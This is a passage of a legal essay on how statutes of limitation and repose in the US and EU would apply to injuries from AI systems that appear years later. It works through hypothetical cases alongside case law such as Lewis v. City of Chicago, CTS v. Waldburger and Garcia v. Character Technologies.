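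Andrews also argued that liability arises only when a person suffers actual loss, much as Markman later held for the Michigan claimants, but she raised this argument too late for the Court to decide it. Welborn (2004) notes in *Identity Theft and the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that the justices doubted the argument would have helped her, because her losses seemed to have begun with the disclosures.

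Congress changed the limit in December 2003. Under the U.S. Code's *Jurisdiction of courts; limitation of actions* (2024), a person now has two years from discovering the violation or five years from the violation itself to sue, whichever ends first. PolicyRisk's *Jurisdiction of Courts; Limitation of Actions* shows the same text in April 2026. Andrews would have met both limits for all four disclosures. But the five-year limit works like a repose period, since it can expire before the victim learns of the violation.

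The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans lending discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age, has no general discovery rule in its time limit. The U.S. Code allows five years to sue from "the date of the occurrence of the violation". But if a regulator or the Attorney General starts a case within those five years, a victim of the same discrimination gets one year from the start of that case.

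Suppose the bank in Case C refused the applicant on 1 March 2027 and the audit came out on 1 March 2034. If the error came from a credit agency's unlawful handling of his file, his claim under the first statute would have expired in March 2032. Discovering the error in 2034 would not help, because the earlier deadline applies. If the model had discriminated against him, his claim under the equal-credit statute would have expired on the same day. Even if a regulator had sued the bank on the last possible day in 2032, extending his equal-credit deadline to early 2033, the audit would have come at least a year too late.

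He may also have no claim under either. A model that misreads everybody's income does not discriminate, and a bank that calculates a score from its own records may not have used a credit report. He would then need to sue under another statute or in negligence. A negligence claim might have a more generous discovery rule, but purely financial losses like his are hard to recover in negligence, and the EU's new product liability directive excludes them.

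Someone who finds an error three or four years later is better off than they would have been before 2003. A lender that audits its models every year might well find an error by then. So for Case C, the length of the limit matters less than how soon somebody checks the model, which the applicant can't control.

### Job applicants and repeated use

Rejected job applicants have far less time. Before suing under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal discrimination statute, they must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The deadline is 180 days from the discrimination, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law, according to the law firm Correia Puth. An applicant rejected by an employer's screening tool on 1 March 2027 would have until 28 August or 26 December of that year to file.

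Courts enforce these deadlines to the day. Pospis Law's *Discrimination Claims Dismissed as Untimely Filed at the EEOC* describes a FedEx worker whose case was dismissed because she filed her charge 322 days after losing her job. Courts usually count from the day the applicant learns of the rejection, even if she has no reason to suspect discrimination. An applicant who accepts an automated rejection will almost certainly miss the deadline unless someone else uncovers a pattern of discrimination within the year.

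The same time limit can apply when the government sues. The EEOC sued Kaplan, a higher education company, for rejecting job applicants because of their credit histories, which it said excluded a disproportionate number of Black applicants. KMK Law's *Ohio Judge Thwarts EEOC Effort* reports a dispute over whether the case could cover applicants rejected more than 300 days before the charge that prompted the investigation. Those applicants could hardly have detected the pattern themselves.

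The deadline is less severe if each use of a tool counts as a new wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrow view of this in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007). Lilly Ledbetter, who worked at a tyre plant in Alabama for almost twenty years, complained in 1998 that her supervisors had kept her pay below the men's because of her sex. The Court held, five to four, that the 180-day filing period ran from each discriminatory pay decision, and that later pay cheques did not restart it even though those decisions had made them smaller. Justice Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that workers often do not know what their colleagues earn.

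Congress reversed the decision in 2009 with the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act. The time limit now also restarts whenever an employer pays wages that result from a discriminatory pay decision, although workers can recover back pay for only the two years before they file a charge. Because the Act covers pay, it would help a driver whose wages a biased algorithm keeps low, but not someone an algorithm rejected once for a job.

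*Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) is more useful to applicants. In 1995 Chicago gave a written test to more than 26,000 firefighter applicants. In January 1996 it announced that it would choose only from those who scored at least 89 out of 100, and told people with lower passing scores that it would probably not call them. The cut-off excluded a disproportionate number of Black applicants. The city hired from the top group in May and October 1996, and repeatedly over the following years. An applicant filed the first discrimination charge in March 1997, more than 300 days after the announcement and the first round of hiring.

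Chicago argued that everyone had known about the cut-off since January 1996 and that the later hiring rounds followed from it, but a unanimous Court disagreed. Title VII forbids an employer to use a practice that has an unjustified disparate impact, meaning it harms one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. Chicago used the practice each time it filled a class from the list, so a charge filed within 300 days of any round was in time for that round.

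*Ledbetter* had a different outcome because it concerned intentional discrimination. Ledbetter had to show that somebody acted with a discriminatory motive within the charging period, and issuing a routine pay cheque involved no new motive. Motive is irrelevant in a disparate-impact case, so applying an old rule again can be a violation in itself. Most complaints about biased models allege disparate impact, since it is hard to prove that anyone meant the model to discriminate.

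### A model that scores people every day

*Lewis* would help many people who are subject to an AI system for years. If an employer adopts a biased screening tool in 2027 and still uses it in 2034, an applicant it rejects in 2034 has a new 300 days to file a charge. The employer could not defeat her claim by showing that it announced the tool seven years earlier.

However, the applicant rejected in 2027 gains nothing from the system's later use on other people. The Chicago applicants benefited because the city passed over the same people again in every hiring round. Case C as described involves a single refusal, so *Lewis* would not make the claim timely.

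The answer might change if he stayed with the bank. Suppose its model rescored him every day until 2034 and each time set too high an interest rate on his credit card. If a court applied the reasoning of *Lewis* to the equal-credit statute, he could sue in March 2034 over the excess interest since March 2029, though still not over the 2027 refusal. If the model had scored him only once and the bank had kept charging the resulting rate, the bank would argue, as Goodyear did, that the later bills were merely consequences of the original decision. He could not use the 2009 Act to rebut that argument because it does not apply to lending.

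Whether a customer still has a claim could therefore depend on how the bank built its system. The distinction has some basis, though it seems arbitrary to the customer, who pays the same amount either way. A bank that runs the model again has a new chance to correct it, and a daily score also creates a dated record of what the bank did.

Whether *Lewis* extends to credit is uncertain, because the Court relied on the wording of Title VII. *TRW* gives the argument some support, since the justices treated four disclosures of one file as separate violations, each with its own date. A daily score that nobody acts on would be a weaker basis for a claim. It might cause no loss, and the Michigan justices would not start the time limit on a due-process claim for damages before the state had taken something.

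### Mobley v. Workday

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the most prominent American lawsuit over an AI hiring tool, Derek Mobley and three other applicants allege that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against them by race, age or disability. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports that in May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which HR Dive describes as nationwide.

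The rulings so far address questions other than time limits. Bussing reports in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that in March 2026 the court rejected Workday's argument that the federal age-discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. In June 2026 the court decided which new claims the applicants could add and whether California law could apply to people outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe that order in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* without mentioning any decision on the 300-day limit. The case may still test how *Lewis* applies when one vendor's tool screens the same person for many employers. Each rejection would probably have its own date, so an applicant who kept applying would have a recent rejection.

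On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused the applicants' request for the results of Workday's bias tests. The judge found the results confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose of the tests was legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that other companies arrange their bias testing in the same way. If many do, fewer applicants will see an audit like the one in Case C. Public investigators are also less likely to uncover hidden bias, since the EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close all investigations of disparate-impact claims.

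### Copying during training

Few courts have ruled on time limits in suits over generative AI. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York did so in April 2025, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*. The *New York Times* sued in December 2023, and a group of other newspapers sued in April 2024. They alleged that OpenAI had copied their articles to train its language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Copyright claims have a three-year limit, and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the claims about copying in 2019 and 2020.

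The case resembles a hidden harm because OpenAI allegedly made the copies inside its own systems, where the newspapers could not see them. Courts in New York apply a discovery rule to copyright, so the question was whether the newspapers should have known about the alleged copying more than three years before they sued. OpenAI said it was "common knowledge" by 2020 that its training data included their work. It pointed to an article on Microsoft's website from May 2020 and to a report that the *Times* itself published on 24 November 2020, three years and one month before it sued. In that report, a *Times* journalist wrote that OpenAI's model had learned by analysing nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet.

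Judge Stein refused to dismiss the claims because OpenAI had not explained why the newspapers would have seen the Microsoft article, and a general statement that a model had learned from the internet did not show that OpenAI had copied these publishers' articles. Copyright owners have no general duty to search the internet for infringement, and large, experienced publishers do not face a stricter test.

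This reasoning would help someone like the applicant in Case C. If a publisher does not discover a claim by printing an article about how a model works, a borrower hardly does so by reading that banks use unreliable models. So general publicity alone should not start the credit-reporting statute's two-year period. But the five-year period would still end the applicant's claim in 2032.

The ruling is much weaker as a precedent for personal injury. It is one trial judge's reading of a federal copyright statute, and it would not bind the state courts that decide most injury cases. Judge Stein also decided the point from the newspapers' complaints and a few published articles, and said evidence from the parties' files might still show the newspapers knew earlier. McCarthy, in *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, describes the whole decision as a series of narrow holdings.

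Two differences matter more for someone like the woman in Case A. OpenAI had to prove that the newspapers should have known, whereas a Californian who relies on the discovery rule has to explain why she could not have found out sooner. The newspapers also had no visible damage to prompt an investigation, but a psychiatric illness is visible damage, and under New York's rule for harmful substances, symptoms alone can start the time limit.

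### Would a notice start the clock?

Several laws in force in 2026 require firms to give people some information about automated decisions. An American lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant and either give its specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must also name the agency that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy. Neither duty requires the lender to say that software made the decision. Employers in New York City must tell candidates at least ten business days before using certain automated hiring tools, and since January 2026 employers in Illinois have had to tell applicants and staff when they use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal decisions. EU data-protection law requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions they make entirely by automated means, and to give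 meaningful information about the logic behind them.

When a time limit runs from the violation, as the five-year limit in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does, a notice doesn't affect it, because the limit doesn't depend on what the applicant knows. If the limit instead runs from discovery, the effect of a notice depends on what it would have led the applicant to discover.

In *TRW*, the government suggested that a refusal of credit would by itself alert a consumer that an agency had mishandled her file. Ginsburg doubted this. She wrote that a refusal might make someone who always paid her bills suspicious, but it would start the time limit under a discovery rule only if a reasonably diligent person who investigated would have learned of the injury.

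On that reasoning, a notice saying only that a bank uses an automated system should not start the time limit in Case C. The applicant could ask for his credit report, find it accurate and still not know that the model had misread it. The time limit would be much more likely to start if the notice gave the income figure the model used and that figure was plainly wrong. New York City's notice comes before the tool has scored anyone, so it cannot reveal an error in a particular decision. An employer might still argue that a candidate who received the notice should have asked questions after being rejected.

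A detailed notice would still leave the applicant better off. If he recognised the wrong income figure in March 2027, his two years to sue under the credit-reporting statute would end in March 2029 instead of March 2032. Without the notice, however, he would not have learned of the error until 2034, two years after the later deadline.

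## Outer limits in American law: statutes of repose

A discovery rule, however generous, does not help someone whose repose period has already ended. If an injury appears thirteen or fifteen years after an AI system's release, whether the injured person can still sue depends heavily on the state. Some states cut off product claims after ten years and a few allow fifteen, but most have no such limit.

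### The polluted wells in Asheville

In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (Kennedy, 2014), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far a repose period differs from a limitation period. CTS ran an electronics plant in Asheville, North Carolina, from 1959 to 1985 and stored trichloroethylene and other industrial chemicals there. In 1987 it sold the land, promising that the site was environmentally sound, and the buyer later sold parts of it to individuals. Some of these owners and their neighbours said they learned from the Environmental Protection Agency in 2009 that their well water was contaminated. They sued CTS in 2011.

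North Carolina allowed three years to sue from when the damage became apparent or should have become apparent, and the owners sued within that time. But the state also had a ten-year repose period, which ran from the defendant's last act or omission. CTS's last act was the sale in 1987, so the repose period ended in 1997, twelve years before the owners learned that their water was contaminated.

The owners relied on CERCLA, a federal hazardous-waste statute. When Congress passed the statute in 1980, it also ordered a study of whether state law gave victims of pollution an adequate remedy. The study group recommended in 1982 that states adopt a discovery rule and repeal their repose statutes. In 1986 Congress added a section to CERCLA that overrides the starting date in a state's "statute of limitations" if that date is earlier than the day the claimant knew, or should have known, that the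 pollutant caused the harm. The section does not mention repose. A federal appeal court found the wording ambiguous and read it in the owners' favour, because Congress had meant to help people in their position.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two, for reasons set out in Barclay's (2015) comment, also titled *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*. Justice Kennedy observed that the section uses the term "statute of limitations" four times, although the study group had treated repose as a separate problem. The section is also written for claims that already exist, whereas a repose period can prevent a claim from ever arising. Finally, it delays the starting date for children, which would be odd for a repose period, since such periods are not normally paused for anyone.

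Kennedy also distinguished limitation periods from repose periods by purpose. A limitation period is meant to make people pursue the claims they know about, so a court may excuse someone who had no chance to sue. A repose period reflects a legislature's judgment that a defendant should be free of liability after a set time, so it applies however careful the claimant was.

Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Breyer, dissented. She considered a repose period only "a limitations period unattended by a discovery rule". Congress had set out to solve the problem the study group described, and she thought it could not be solved while repose statutes still ended claims early. She also feared that polluters would hide contamination until the period ran out. Ginsburg probably had the better account of what Congress wanted, but Congress had the study group's advice on repose and did not use the word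 "repose" in the statute.

North Carolina's legislature responded within about three weeks by exempting groundwater claims from the ten-year period. The exemption did not help Marines and their families who said polluted water at Camp Lejeune, a base in the state, had made them ill. As Barclay explains, a federal appeals court held that it applied only to future cases, because under North Carolina law a defendant gains a vested right once the repose period expires. Their lawsuits remained barred until Congress passed a special statute in 2022. A state legislature that waits until the 2040s to deal with delayed AI injuries could face the same obstacle.

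### Where product repose periods apply

White and Williams' *Nationwide Limitation and Repose Periods*, a law firm's chart from November 2023, shows product repose rules in 17 states.

| Main period | States |
|---|---|
| 7 years | Colorado (new manufacturing equipment only) |
| 10 years | Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Kansas, Nebraska, Ohio, Oregon, Tennessee |
| 12 years | Florida, North Carolina, Washington |
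| 15 years | Iowa, Texas, Wisconsin |

Courts in Alabama, Arizona, New Hampshire, North Dakota and Rhode Island have struck down similar statutes. Sources disagree about Illinois. Eggen lists its statute as invalid since 1997, but White and Williams show it as still covering strict-liability claims. California, New York and Pennsylvania have no product repose period. Congress has enacted one for small aircraft but not for products in general.

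In most of the 17 states, the period starts when someone first buys the product or takes delivery of it. In Wisconsin it starts at manufacture, and in Colorado at first use. Colorado's narrow rule could matter in Case D, because a developer might persuade a court that control code is part of the factory machine it runs. The seven-year period would then end in January 2034, five years before the accident.

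Some of these rules are less absolute than the one in North Carolina. In Idaho and Kansas, courts presume after ten years that a product has outlived its useful safe life, but a claimant can rebut this with clear and convincing evidence. In Washington, a claimant can still win after twelve years by showing that the product was probably within its useful safe life. The worker in Case D could reasonably argue that the software was still within its useful safe life, because code does not physically deteriorate. The developer would struggle to dispute this if it was still supporting the code in 2039.

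Other statutes cover only certain kinds of claim. Illinois and Wisconsin apply theirs to strict liability claims but not to negligence claims. Georgia exempts claims that a manufacturer failed to warn of a known danger. If the developer in Case A discovered in the 2030s that childhood use was harmful and gave no warning, a Georgia claimant might use that exemption in 2040.

Unusually, Nebraska applies the repose period of the place of manufacture to goods made elsewhere, with a minimum of ten years. If that place has no repose period, Nebraska does not impose one. A Nebraskan worker hurt by a California developer's code might therefore face no outer limit, while one hurt by locally written code would have ten years. Nobody has settled where a model is "made" if a company designs it in one state and trains it in another.

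Many of the statutes have exceptions for particular hazards. Connecticut gives people injured by asbestos eighty years from last exposure instead of its usual ten-year limit, and Ohio has exceptions for asbestos, DES and medical devices. Iowa and Kansas also exempt claims of fraudulent concealment and intentional misrepresentation. Where a statute has no fraud exception, Barclay suggests that judges may find it harder to create one after *Waldburger*, because the Court described repose as absolute.

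### Texas, Tennessee and California

Texas gives claimants fifteen years from the date the defendant sold the product. In Case D that period would run until January 2042. The worker is injured in 2039 and has the ordinary two years to sue, so he can bring his claim until 2041. The woman in Case A could also sue after her diagnosis in 2040, but only until January 2042.

The word "sale" fits a companion chatbot poorly, since the app may be free. A court could count from the app's release, from the day the user opened an account or from her first payment. The girl in Case A started using the app in 2027, so the choice hardly affects her. But someone who joined in 2035 would have about seven years to sue if the court counted from release, and fifteen if it counted from the day she joined.

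Texas has an exception for slow diseases, which Eggen quotes in full. The claimant must allege that she was exposed to the product within fifteen years of its first sale, that the exposure caused her disease, and that no symptoms serious enough to alert a reasonable person appeared within those fifteen years. The patient in Case B seems to qualify. He was treated in 2028, and his cancer appeared in 2043, after the fifteen years ended in March 2042. The developer could reply that he was exposed to radiation, not to its software. That seems too literal, since the software set the dose, but no court has decided the point.

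A developer might also try to avoid the fifteen-year period in Case D. Texas has a separate ten-year repose period for people who construct or repair an "improvement to real property", such as a building. If a contractor installed the control code while building a factory, it could argue that the code was part of the improvement. If that argument succeeded, the period would have ended in January 2037 and the worker would lose. Tennessee allows only four years for such claims. Eggen describes similar disputes over asbestos. An Iowa court treated asbestos as a product because the worker had been exposed before anyone attached it to a building. In Wisconsin, a claim survived because the worker had been repairing pipe insulation, which did not count as an improvement.

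Tennessee has a stricter product rule. A claimant must sue within ten years of the product's first purchase or within one year after its "anticipated life" ends, whichever is earlier. The anticipated life ends on the expiry date the manufacturer puts on the product, if the law requires one. In *Montgomery v. Wyeth* (2009), this rule barred the claim of a woman who had taken a drug in 1997. Doctors diagnosed her with pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) in 2005, and she sued within six months. She had met the limitation period and was still within ten years of purchase. But the manufacturer had given the drug a three-year shelf life, which counted whether or not she knew the expiry date, and according to Eggen the time to sue had ended in September 2000.

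Software does not normally carry a legally required expiry date, so the ten-year limit would probably govern an AI claim in Tennessee. If a later law made developers state when support for a model would end, they could argue that this date was an expiry date and shortened the period. Even under the ten-year limit, the claims in Cases A and D would end in January 2037 and the claim against the developer in Case B two months later, before any of the three injuries appears.

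Tennessee's exceptions cover only asbestos and silicone breast implants. In *Adams v. Air Liquide America* (2014), a sandblaster with silicosis and lung cancer argued that the state could not reasonably exempt asbestos but not silica. The court disagreed, reasoning that asbestos was officially listed as a toxic substance and silica was not, and that silicosis was a workplace disease, while asbestos also harmed people in homes and schools. Eggen points out that both dusts scar the lungs and cause cancer, and that exposure to both typically happens at work. Since the court would not extend the asbestos exception to such a similar hazard, Tennessee courts are very unlikely to extend it to chatbots.

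In California, the limitation period is the only time limit in Cases A, B and D, at least for claims against a developer. If the woman in Case A had no reason to suspect the chatbot until 2055, she would have until 2057 to sue, thirty years after she used it. Repose statutes are meant to prevent this kind of open-ended exposure.

A user may live in Tennessee and the developer may be based in California, so the parties may first have to argue about which state's law applies. Eggen gives the example of children who sued over birth defects from Depakote, a prescription drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. A federal court in Illinois applied Indiana's repose period and dismissed their claims, although an Illinois provision would have paused the time limit for minors.

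### When an exception does not fit an AI injury

Legislatures wrote most of the exceptions after disasters involving particular materials. The lists in Iowa and Kansas are longer than Tennessee's and include asbestos, dioxins and any substance that federal regulators find unreasonably dangerous under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Exceptions for substances would not cover harm from a chatbot conversation or faulty code.

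A general exception for disease, such as Wisconsin's simple exemption for claims over a "latent disease", looks more promising for Case A. The woman has a diagnosed illness that took years to appear, and the exception exists for illnesses that appear late. The developer would answer that legislators had cancers and lung diseases in mind, and that emotional harm from a conversation is a different kind of injury. Her argument seems stronger for a recognised illness such as severe depression than for loneliness or dependence on the app. The Texas exception would be harder for her to use even if her illness counted as a disease, because it also refers to "exposure" and covers only people whose symptoms begin after the fifteen years.

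In *Stahle v. CTS* (2016), a federal appeals court held that North Carolina's general ten-year period covers latent injuries but not diseases. Eggen notes that the court found little direct support for this in North Carolina decisions. On that reading, a claimant with a psychiatric illness might avoid the general period by calling the illness a disease, although the state's twelve-year period for products would remain.

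Florida's wording avoids much of this problem. The state lifts its twelve-year limit for people who used a product, or were exposed to it, during those twelve years but whose injury appeared only afterwards. The woman in Case A used the chatbot in 2027 and became ill in 2040, after the twelve years would have ended in January 2039. Her claim would survive without any dispute over whether she had a disease or had been exposed to anything.

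Even Florida's exception would not help the worker in Case D, because he was hurt by a dormant defect, not a latent injury. Among the exceptions that Eggen examines, Idaho's comes closest to covering him. It lifts the ten-year period if the dangerous aspect of the product existed at delivery but an ordinary, reasonably prudent person could not have discovered it within ten years. A bug that nobody could reasonably have found until 2039 seems to qualify. But if a newer AI model could have found it in 2035, the developer would argue that it was discoverable in time, and the court would have to decide whether an ordinary person would have run such a check.

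### Is an AI system a product?

A repose period for products covers software only if software counts as a product, which is uncertain. The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal court in Florida issued on 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following conversations with a character on Character.AI. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, the defendants argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech or, alternatively, that the app was a service and not a product.

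The judge let the product claim continue. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, but the judge reasoned that alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

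The ruling came before any trial, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. It does not bind courts in other states. When Morrison Foerster wrote, a similar suit against the company in a Texas federal court was still awaiting a decision. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like Garcia's may give claimants false hope. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* says decisions on the question are only "starting to trickle in".

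No published decision appears to have applied a repose statute to an AI system. This is unsurprising because a ten-year period for Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, could not end before 2032. Garcia sued soon after her son's death, so whether the app was a product affected only what she had to prove. In a suit filed after the repose period, the same question could also determine whether the plaintiff can sue at all.

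In Case A in Tennessee, the woman's deadline and what she must prove depend on whether the chatbot is a product or a service. If it is a product, she can use strict liability and does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but her time to sue ran out in January 2037. If it is a service, the product repose period does not apply. White and Williams list no general outer limit for negligence in Tennessee, so she could sue within a year of discovering her claim in 2040. She would then have to prove that the developer had been careless in 2027, using whatever records still existed.

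Both sides might therefore reverse their usual positions. The defendants in *Garcia* had good reason to call their app a service, but a developer facing a late claim in Tennessee in 2040 would want its chatbot to count as a product, and the claimant would want it not to. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, she might try to base her case on what the chatbot said to her and leave out its design. But the developer could then argue that the conversations were protected speech.

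In some states, an outer limit would apply even if the chatbot were classed as a service. Barclay counts five states with a general repose statute that covers more than products. North Carolina's ten years run from the defendant's last act, and Kansas and Oregon also have ten-year limits. Connecticut allows only three years from the act for negligence, but ten years for products, or longer if the product is still within its useful safe life. A Connecticut claimant in Case A would lose her negligence claim in about 2030, when she is 14. Classing the chatbot as a product would let her argue that it was still within its useful safe life.

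### Medical claims in Case B

The patient in Case B could sue the hospital as well as the developer, but many states have repose periods for medical malpractice that are shorter than their product periods. Tennessee allows three years from the act, Ohio four, Wisconsin five and Texas ten. White and Williams list no malpractice period longer than ten years. For an overdose in 2028, all of the listed periods would therefore end by 2038, five years before the cancer appeared.

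Several states make an exception for a foreign object that a surgeon leaves inside a patient. In Ohio, the four-year period does not apply to such cases, and Tennessee gives the patient a year from discovery. An incorrect radiation dose is just as invisible to the patient, but it leaves no object behind. Tennessee also makes an exception for fraudulent concealment, which might apply if the hospital knew about the incorrect dose and hid it. That exception would not help the patient if the staff never noticed the model's mistake.

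In California, a patient instead has three years from the injury or one year from discovering it, whichever ends first. If the injury is the overdose, his time ended in 2031. If it is the cancer, he could sue the hospital in 2043 or 2044. He would point out that the statute refers to the injury, not the treatment.

According to Eggen, Idaho allows thirty years to sue over injuries from ionizing radiation, counted from the last event that caused the injury. If this rule covers medical radiation from a machine that relied on faulty software, the patient who received the overdose in 2028 would have until 2058 to sue.

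The difference between the two defendants could affect how much the patient recovers. In Texas, he could probably still sue the developer in 2043 under the disease exception, but he would be five years too late to sue the hospital. The developer might then blame the hospital's staff for failing to check the dose. If the jury agreed, the patient would have no claim left against the staff.

### Challenges under state constitutions

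Many state constitutions contain an open-courts clause, which broadly guarantees people access to the courts for their injuries. Claimants argue that a repose period breaks this guarantee when it ends a claim before the injury occurs. Other claimants rely on equal-protection clauses, because two people hurt by the same product can have different rights depending on when they fell ill.

Alabama's highest court accepted the open-courts argument in 1982. The legislature had said that product lawsuits were raising consumer prices and insurance costs, but the court thought it unreasonable to suppose that barring claims over products more than ten years old would lower them. New Hampshire's court struck down a product repose statute in 1983 on equal-protection grounds, partly because it abolished some claims before they arose. North Dakota's court found in 2000 that the legislature had seen no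 evidence that awards over old products harmed sellers.

But most challenges have failed. Idaho's highest court upheld the state's product statute against both kinds of argument in 1990. Utah's upheld a repose statute for builders in 1999 because the legislature had identified the problems it wanted to solve. Utah's current statute says that injuries become "highly remote" with time, while builders must keep paying for insurance and storing documents. Courts that uphold these laws usually ask only whether the legislature had a rational reason, and leave the choice of the best policy to elected politicians. Defendants can also use Kennedy's account of repose in *Waldburger* to argue that if the legislature never allowed a claim to arise after ten years, the claimant has not lost anything she once had.

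Eggen replies that legislatures cannot consistently argue both that late injuries are rare and that lawsuits over them are ruinous, since rare injuries should not cost defendants much. This is a fair criticism, but insurers may still charge high rates for a few claims they cannot predict.

Courts can also change their minds. Indiana exempted some asbestos claims from its ten-year period, but only those against companies that mined and sold raw asbestos. The state's highest court upheld this distinction in 2003 but rejected it in 2016, because workers developed the same diseases whether they had handled raw asbestos or products that contained it. In 2016 the court also said that the product repose period does not apply to "protracted exposure to an inherently dangerous foreign substance". That wording might help people injured by other chemicals, but it would do little for someone harmed by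 a chatbot.

In an AI case, the strength of a challenge to a statute of repose might depend on who controlled the system. In 1988 North Dakota's Supreme Court upheld a repose period for builders, who usually lose control of a building once they finish it. It later refused to extend that reasoning to manufacturers. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps far more control than a builder or an ordinary manufacturer, so the woman in Case A could argue that the usual reason for repose does not apply. The argument is weaker in Case D if the developer sold the code in 2027 and had no access to it afterward. Either challenge would probably fail in Tennessee, where a federal appeals court upheld the product statute in 1983 and the state's own courts have since defended its narrow exceptions.

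### The four cases in three states

The table assumes that each AI system counts as a product, that the developer first sold it on the release or installation date, and that nothing paused or restarted the clock. It also assumes that the construction statutes do not apply to Case D.

| Case | Texas | Tennessee | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: illness diagnosed in 2040 | In time if she sues by January 2042 | Too late since January 2037 | No product repose; two years from when she should suspect the chatbot |
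| B: cancer in 2043, claim against the developer | Fifteen years ended in March 2042, but the disease exception probably applies | Too late since March 2037 | No product repose; two years from when he should suspect an error |
| B: claim against the hospital | Too late since 2038 | Too late since 2031, unless the hospital concealed the error | Depends on whether the "injury" is the overdose or the cancer |
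| C: loan refusal discovered in 2034 | Product repose probably irrelevant; federal credit claims expired in 2032 | Same as Texas | Same as Texas |
| D: worker injured in 2039 | In time until 2041 | Too late since January 2037 | In time until 2041 |

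## The European and British ten-year limit and the 25-year exception

American outer limits vary from state to state, and some states have none, but Europe's are close to uniform. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, sets the same time limits for strict product liability claims in all 27 member states. Member states may not set longer or shorter limits, so the worker in Case D could not get more time by suing in a different one.

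The directive also treats software as a product and counts providing it free in the course of business as supply, two points that American courts still struggle with. The developer of a free companion chatbot therefore could not argue that it had never sold anything. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

### Three years, ten years and 25 years

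The three-year limitation period starts when the claimant knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the product's defectiveness and the identity of a firm they can hold liable. Most American discovery rules require less knowledge. When the patient in Case B gets his diagnosis in 2043, he may learn that radiotherapy probably caused his cancer, which would be enough to start the period under *Kubrick*. Under the directive, the period doesn't start until he also has reason to know that the planning model was defective and which company is liable for it. If he could first have learned this from a hospital physicist's testimony in 2046, he has until 2049 to sue.

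The repose period, which the directive calls an expiry period, is ten years. It runs from the day the product was first supplied in the EU, which the directive calls placing on the market, so an earlier American release does not count. If a firm uses a product commercially before anyone has supplied it, such as a factory running control code it generated for itself, the period runs from that first use. A substantial modification can start a new period. Otherwise, an injured person who has not started proceedings within the ten years loses the right to compensation, regardless of what she knew.

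For software, even the starting date can be unclear. Suppose a developer releases an app in 2027 and a user installs it in 2035. The ten years could run from 2027, when the developer first supplied the software in the EU, or from 2035, when it supplied that user's copy. Each car or drill has its own date. An app that runs on the developer's servers has no individual items in the same sense, and a developer would say that "first" supply means the original release. On that reading, the user who installed the app in 2035 would have only two years of protection left.

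The directive makes one exception to the ten-year limit. If someone could not start proceedings in that time "due to the latency of a personal injury", the limit is 25 years from the same starting date. The three-year limitation period still applies within those 25 years, so a woman who in 2040 learns everything she needs to know must start proceedings by 2043 and cannot wait until 2052.

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed 15 years for the longer limit in 2022. After negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, eventually agreed on 25. A 15-year limit would have barred the claim in Case B, because it would have run from March 2027 to March 2042, ending a year before the patient's cancer appeared. The woman in Case A would have had until January 2042 to claim, which is less than two years if her diagnosis came in the spring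 of 2040.

### Systems released before 9 December 2026

The new limits cover only products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The original text applied them to products released "after 9 December" and kept the 1985 directive for products released before that date, so neither set of rules covered products released on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

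Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which has a ten-year limit with no exception for latent injury. If the developer in Case A had released its chatbot on 8 December 2026 instead of in January 2027, the woman's right to compensation would end in December 2036, more than three years before her diagnosis. If the developer had released it one day later, her right could last until December 2051.

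The date on which a person uses a chatbot does not affect which rules apply. A child who starts using a 2026 product in 2030 is still under the old rules, unless the developer has by then changed it so much that the law treats it as new. Many people who use AI systems over the next few years will therefore have a shorter outer limit than they might expect from the date of their injury.

In Case D, the worker might have to choose which product to blame. The control code entered service in January 2027, so the new directive covers it. But if he blames the model that wrote the code, and that model reached the European market in 2025, the 1985 directive applies and his ten years end in 2035. He would also have to persuade a court that the 1985 directive covers software, since it refers only to movable things and electricity.

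Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, its residents may struggle to use the new rules, because a directive binds governments, and individuals generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. A delay of a year or two should do little harm to people with latent injuries, because nobody will need the 25-year exception before December 2036. A late national law would still help them as long as it covers every product released since 9 December 2026.

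### Two Swiss asbestos cases

Switzerland, which is outside the EU, also had a ten-year limit that, like the one in the 1985 directive, could end a claim before the victim fell ill. Two families challenged the Swiss limit before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing, which includes the right to bring a civil claim before a court.

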